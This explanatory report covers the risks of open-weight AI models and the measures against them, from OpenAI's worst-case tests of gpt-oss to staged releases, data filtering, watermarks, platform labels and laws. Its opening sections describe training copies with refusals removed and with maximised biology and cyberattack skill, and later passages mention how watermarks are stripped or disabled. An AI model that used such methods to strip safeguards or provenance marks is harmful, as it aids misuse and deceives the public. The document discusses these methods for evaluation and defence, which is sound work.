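No safeguard is certain to last, so a developer needs to know what its model could do without any. Ordinary safety tests measure how often the published version refuses harmful requests, which reveals little about an altered copy. OpenAI therefore made more dangerous copies of gpt-oss and kept them private. Some had only stopped refusing. It trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cyberattacks, assuming a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing.

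Wallace and colleagues compared these copies with o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The worsened copy beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It generally outscored the other open models, though often only slightly. In tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access.

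In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and no model, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference.

Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI had already placed o3 below that level. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the worsened copies had not reached it either. The company also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It judged the added risk to be small and published the weights.

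The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated the added risk, because OpenAI had not given its rivals' models the same harmful training. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, since OpenAI could still monitor o3's users. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it acknowledges that it may not have reached the limit of what its open model could do.

When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. Thinking Machines has since reported one for Inkling. It trained copies to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with dangerous science or cyberattacks than existing open models did. Thinking Machines describes no extra training to make the copies more capable, so its test appears less demanding than OpenAI's. The company did have four outside organisations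 test Inkling before release.

### Releasing a model in stages

Laboratory tests can't predict everything people will try. A developer can learn more by widening access gradually, and can still withdraw the model at any stage before publishing the weights. The stages in the table follow Thinking Machines' account.

| Who gets access | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Selected security teams send requests | Which flaws in other software the model can find, so that their owners can repair them first |
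| Vetted users fine-tune the model on the developer's computers | What the model can do after further training |
| Vetted researchers examine its internal workings | How easily its safeguards fail |
| The public uses a monitored service | How people misuse the model, and which faults appear in ordinary use |

Z.AI used a short version of this process for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company wrote on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, that its ability in cyberattacks "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims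 GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia AI wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so he is not a detached observer.

It is hard to tell what the two-week delay achieved. Z.AI announced that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and two weeks is little time to fix that many and get users to install the fixes. The company's description of GLM-5.3 lists its scores on public tests but gives no results from the safety evaluation. After the release, people downloaded the weights about 410,000 times in a month.

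Another weakness of monitored access is that it mostly reveals careless or impulsive misuse, because people planning something serious have good reason to wait for the weights. To continue monitoring, the developer could keep a small part of the model on its own computers and publish the rest. But Casper and colleagues report that outsiders can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, at least in small models, and the constant communication between the two parts slows everything down.

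### What this does for bias

Most of this research concerns attackers, but bias usually arises without one. An employer that uses an open model to screen applicants doesn't want to make it unfair, so a correction only needs to survive ordinary fine-tuning, not sabotage. This makes testing before release especially valuable for bias. During a limited release, outsiders could run name and dialect tests, and the developer could correct the problems they find before copies of the flawed version spread. A stage of monitored public access could also reveal false statements that the developer's own tests had missed.

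Filtering training data is less promising against bias. Knowledge of a particular virus comes from a small number of documents, but the association between surgeons and men comes from novels, news reports and countless other texts that are individually harmless. A developer can't remove that association by deleting a particular set of documents.

Filtering openly hateful text out of training data has also worked less well than hoped. Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that filtering gives durable protection when it targets whole fields of science, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues describe two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training. They also tested models from one of those studies and found that the filtered ones did not consistently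 resist harmful fine-tuning better than the others.

They suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but no special knowledge to be insulting. The model may also need examples of abuse to recognise and reject it. Rathi and Radford found the opposite effect for specialised knowledge. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model. The explanation fits both results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

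Crude filtering can add bias. C4's developers screened their dataset with a list of banned words, which removed African American Vernacular English far more often than text in general. Filtering more aggressively for toxicity could make a model worse at understanding the people whom the toxic text attacks.

### Why persuasive writing is hard to remove

Disinformation involves attackers, but developers have no clear category of training data to filter out to prevent it. Campaigns for and against vaccination use the same techniques, as do job applications and charity appeals. Even if a developer deleted every political advertisement and opinion column, a model could still learn how to argue by training on court judgments and product reviews. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. To make a model less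 persuasive, a developer would have to make it worse at presenting facts, which is much of what people want it for.

Propagandists also tend to supply the false story themselves. The operators of DC Weekly gave a model existing articles and told it what slant to add. A model can do this without having learned the falsehood in pretraining, just as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer from an abstract they were given. Removing known propaganda sites from the training data, as the developers of TildeOpen did, makes a model less likely to repeat those sites' claims to someone who asks an honest question, but it doesn't address this kind of misuse. A watermark might help readers recognise the model's writing, but it doesn't limit what the model can write.

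Before release, a developer could at least test how far a copy modified to be more harmful shifts people's opinions. Tse and colleagues set limits for risks including large-scale persuasion. But OpenAI trained its modified copies only for biology and cyberattacks, and Thinking Machines tested its own on dangerous science and cyberattacks. Even if the results were worrying, withholding one new model would prevent little, because researchers have already made a laptop-sized Llama model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

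### Is sexual imagery a better target?

Software can recognise most nude pictures, and an image generator can draw offices and landscapes without having been trained on any. But removing only known abuse images from the training data would probably not be enough, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 had also learned from adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children. A developer would need to remove adult sexual material too, which would make the model less useful for medical illustration and some art.

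The protection would probably be easier to undo than it was in biology. Sexual pictures are plentiful, whereas O'Brien and colleagues hope that attackers will struggle to find expert material in biology. Committed offenders already fine-tune image models and share them, so they have the skill and the motive to retrain one. There is little direct evidence either way, however. O'Brien and colleagues studied only text, as did Rathi and Radford, and Casper and colleagues list filtering for other media as an unsolved problem.

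Filtering could do more to stop people who act on impulse. Most of the image editors that AI Forensics tested undressed a woman when simply asked to. If such tools used models that had never learned to draw naked bodies, many users would get no convincing image and might not look for another tool. Filtering would help only as new models replaced the old ones, which can take years, as it has with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

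## What can labels, hosting sites and laws achieve after release?

Nobody can take back a published model, but hosting sites can refuse to offer it, social media companies can label or remove posts made with it, and courts can punish misuse. These measures mostly affect people who use mainstream services or whom the police can identify, and do much less to stop someone who runs a private copy and posts anonymously.

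### Marking and recognising synthetic content

One way to mark a file is to attach a signed record of its origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for these records, known as Content Credentials. When someone makes a picture with a participating tool, the software records the tool and any edits, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the record. Cameras can sign genuine photographs in the same way.

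C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026). Google, OpenAI, Adobe and xAI attach its records to at least some of their output. But the record is separate from the picture, so taking a screenshot, resizing the picture or changing its format can remove the record.

A missing record therefore proves very little. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing record would be suspicious only if nearly all genuine content carried one. A valid record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful either. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that the record describes the file's history, not the event in the picture. A correctly signed photograph of an old flood can still mislead people if someone posts it as today's.

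An invisible watermark survives more handling because it is part of the picture. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes the pixels in a pattern that is too slight for people to notice but that a matching detector can find. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, says the mark is meant to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Apple will too.

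Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on October 6, 2026. In an earlier test by DeepMind researchers, a version for outside companies caught 99.72% of marked images even after the most damaging edits and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Google ran that test itself, and the public detector may perform differently.

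Fairly ordinary handling can still defeat a watermark. EBU Spotlight (2026), a site run by the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector missed a photo of a screen showing one of Google's AI images. In a July test, Reuters found that Meta's detector for its own watermark missed some of the company's images after cropping. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone could also copy a watermark from one picture into another, which could make a genuine photograph look synthetic.

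OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both a signed record and a watermark for images. The record can hold more information, while the watermark is more likely to survive. If OpenAI's checking tool finds neither, it does not indicate whether the picture came from OpenAI.

Labelling is hardest to enforce on open models. A closed service can add marks on its own computers, but someone who runs an open model can skip that step. The code published with the original Stable Diffusion added a watermark, which users could turn off by deleting a line. A developer can instead train a model to produce images that are already marked, but Tse and colleagues note that people can remove such marks by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights.

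A third type of tool needs no mark. Developers train it to recognise traces that image and video generators leave behind, such as unusual patterns of noise. Google offers one to businesses, according to InfoQ (2026), and Nvidia has a video detector aimed at newsrooms. In principle, these detectors can catch the output of open models. But *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes unfamiliar models and deliberately altered pictures as continuing problems for detectors. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with a demonstration version of Nvidia's tool.

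### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

When synthetic pictures are rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag real ones. Suppose that 1% of a million images are synthetic, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. **These figures are an illustration, not measurements of a real product:**

synthetic images flagged = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

real images flagged = 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

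The detector flags 29,300 images, of which only 9,500 (32%) are synthetic. It also misses 500 synthetic ones.

The result depends heavily on how common synthetic images are. If they made up a quarter of the million, the same detector would flag 237,500 synthetic images and 15,000 real ones, and 94% of its flags would be right. Some feeds may already have a similar share of synthetic content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 audit that found AI-generated material in roughly a quarter of top search results for ordinary hashtags on Instagram and TikTok.

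Reducing false alarms also helps a great deal. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of real images, 91% of its flags would be right even if only 1% of all images were synthetic. Watermark detectors may achieve such a low rate, but they can't find synthetic images that have no watermark.

A social media company can therefore rely more on a watermark than on traces. YouTube similarly lets users remove a label that came from its own detection system, but not one based on a more reliable signal.

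### What social media companies label

In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and posted them on four platforms. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable mark. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 and X 7 of 17.

Labelling seems to have improved. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a similar test in March and found that Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 synthetic images. But the two tests used different tools, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears.

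The researchers also downloaded their posts again. Most of the original signed records were gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools can read had survived. If someone copies a post from one site to another, the second site may therefore have less evidence of where the post came from.

Labels were less common on the posts that could do the most harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, using the EU's broad definition, which also covers realistic fake events and places. Only 14 (33%) had a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Still, one would expect a low rate if people who want to deceive remove the marks or choose tools that add none.

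### Do labels change what people believe?

Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people to judge true and false claims in news posts, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in false claims that came with them. But it also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images.

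Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it only described how the picture was made. That mistake makes a false caption on a real photograph more believable. It might do the same for an AI picture that a platform failed to label, which is a serious problem if platforms miss two thirds of the riskiest ones.

The wording of a label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research comparing labels describing how content was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that mentioned only AI did little to change whether people intended to engage with the posts. Warnings were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. They are also harder to apply, because somebody has to judge whether a post is misleading, whereas a platform can add an "AI-generated"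 label automatically.

Labels on written arguments have less effect on persuasion. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 92% of participants believed the label on a political message, yet messages labelled as AI-written were just as persuasive. That may be reasonable, since an argument for a policy can be good whoever wrote it, whereas a video of a confession is evidence only if it is real.

Even so, people don't fully discount a video they know is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a video in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The table gives the average ratings from the second of their three experiments.

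| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| A video with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |
| The deepfake, with no warning | 2.14 |
| The deepfake, after a reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| The deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect, since (2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63. The general reminder was almost as effective, but it also reduced the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who saw a real video of the confession. Reminding people about deepfakes can therefore add to the liar's dividend.

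Each group in this experiment had only about 40 people. The official was fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two more experiments in which a specific warning only partly reduced a deepfake's effect on judgments of guilt.

### Hosting sites, payment firms and search engines

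Removing a model from a hosting site leaves existing copies working, so it mainly stops people who want a quick result and don't know where else to look. Removal has the most effect when the model runs on the site itself, as in a Hugging Face Space, because it stops working for everyone who uses it there.

In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models and images that depict real people. The news site 404 Media reported that users then moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A model that is still on another large site is only slightly harder to find, so a ban by one site works much better if others adopt it too.

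Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent, but the tools that AI Forensics and Transformer found there in 2026 suggest that it enforces the rule unevenly. It sometimes asks users to fix a problem themselves, as its employee did with the apparent copy of LAION-5B. That approach suits an honest mistake better than a model built to make fake pornography of a celebrity.

Pressure from payment companies helped bring about Civitai's ban. The site's card processor had dropped it over sexual content, and Civitai said it needed the new rule to continue talks with possible replacements. Such pressure can change a business's behaviour quickly, without a new law. It has no effect on people who share models for free, and payment companies can also use it against sexual material that is legal and consensual.

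Search engines can make abusive images harder to find. Google said in July 2024 that changes to its search results had reduced exposure to explicit images by over 70% in searches for explicit deepfakes of named people. The figure is Google's own and does not measure how many images remained online.

### Whom the laws reach

| Law | Whom it binds | Does it reach an anonymous person with a local copy? |
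|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duty to mark output | Providers of generative AI systems | Not someone who only uses the copy |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose deepfakes | People and organisations using AI professionally | Not for purely personal use |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers and, from 2027, large platforms and model-hosting sites | No |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms | Yes, if they publish an image and police identify them |
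| UK ban on tools for making child abuse images | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies such a tool | Yes, if police identify them |

Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required AI providers to ensure that their systems' output carries a machine-readable mark. A grace period for older systems ended on December 2. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must also disclose them visibly. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the exemption for personal use could cover many of the people who post deepfakes on social media.

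The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from these transparency duties. The marking duty applies to AI systems, and under the Act, a model is only one part of a system. A company that builds an image app on an open model clearly has to mark the output, but it is less certain whether a developer who publishes only weights has the same duty.

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They exempt open-source developers from some documentation requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The rules put little pressure on someone who removes a model's safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only after using more than a third of the computing power used in the original training,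 and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

An amendment in July 2026 also banned, from December 2, the supply of AI systems for making child abuse images or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban should help against companies that sell "nudify" apps in Europe, but it is much harder to enforce against an anonymous developer elsewhere.

California's law is unusual because it will also bind the sites that host models. Since August 2, 2026, AI providers with over a million monthly users have had to mark their output and offer a free detector. From January 1, 2027, hosting sites may not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't add the required marks, and large platforms may not knowingly strip origin records from content if they can avoid it. A user could still turn off the marking after downloading the model.

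Early compliance with the California law has been poor. After it took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies and found that seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own tool.

The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and try to find identical copies. The Act covers published images, so it doesn't require Hugging Face to remove a model that someone used to make one.

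British law intervenes earlier. Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool designed for producing child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. These offences apply to private copies of open models, but police first have to find the person, which they may do through a seized phone, an informant or a payment record without relying on the model's developer.

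No major proposal in Congress to regulate advanced AI had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Once an open model is released, a government can no longer prevent copies from spreading. But these proposals concern the most advanced models, not the small image generators that offenders already use.

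### Fact-checks, takedowns and help for victims

Some measures, such as fact-checking, work the same way whether a fake came from an open model, a closed one or Photoshop. Fact-checks can reduce belief in a false story, but they may not repair all the damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which standard fact-checks did not fully undo the harm to a politician's reputation. A fact-check can also help people who never read it, because chatbots rejected false stories more often when fact-checkers had covered them.

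Checking a story takes much more work than inventing one, a problem that Şimşek (2026) discusses in *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI*. Fact-checkers therefore have to choose which stories to check. Most of the falsehoods that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied had little potential for harm, so fact-checkers could probably achieve more by checking dangerous claims first. A false medical cure with a few thousand viewers may deserve attention before a silly video with a million.

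The evidence for teaching people to recognise fakes is weaker. In a British poll for Full Fact (2026), only 3% of adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. Full Fact recommends media literacy lessons throughout school and a national plan for responding to false information in a crisis. The poll shows that people lack confidence, but it is not evidence that these measures would help. Clark and Lewandowsky cite earlier studies in which educational warnings failed to stop people being deceived by deepfakes, and one in which such warnings made people distrust real videos as well.

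Fast removal limits how many people see an image, and a legal deadline can make removal much faster. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half as intimate images published without consent. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. American copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to remove content quickly, while the 48-hour rule for intimate images did not yet exist.

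The experiment covered only 50 images on one platform and doesn't show how well the new rule works. A short deadline may also lead a company that fears a penalty to remove a lawful picture rather than investigate the complaint.

Victims can also ask several companies at once to block an image. StopNCII, a service for adults, creates a digital fingerprint of the picture on the victim's own device, and participating companies search for matches without receiving the picture. Microsoft said it had used these fingerprints to act on 268,899 images in Bing's search results by the end of August 2024. In Britain, children can use a similar service called Report Remove, run by the Internet Watch Foundation and Childline.

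Image-fingerprinting services spare victims the task of contacting every site themselves, but the number of blocked images doesn't show how much distress the services prevent. Fingerprints work best against repeated sharing of the same picture. If an offender uses a local model to make a new picture, its fingerprint will be different and the victim will have to report that one too.
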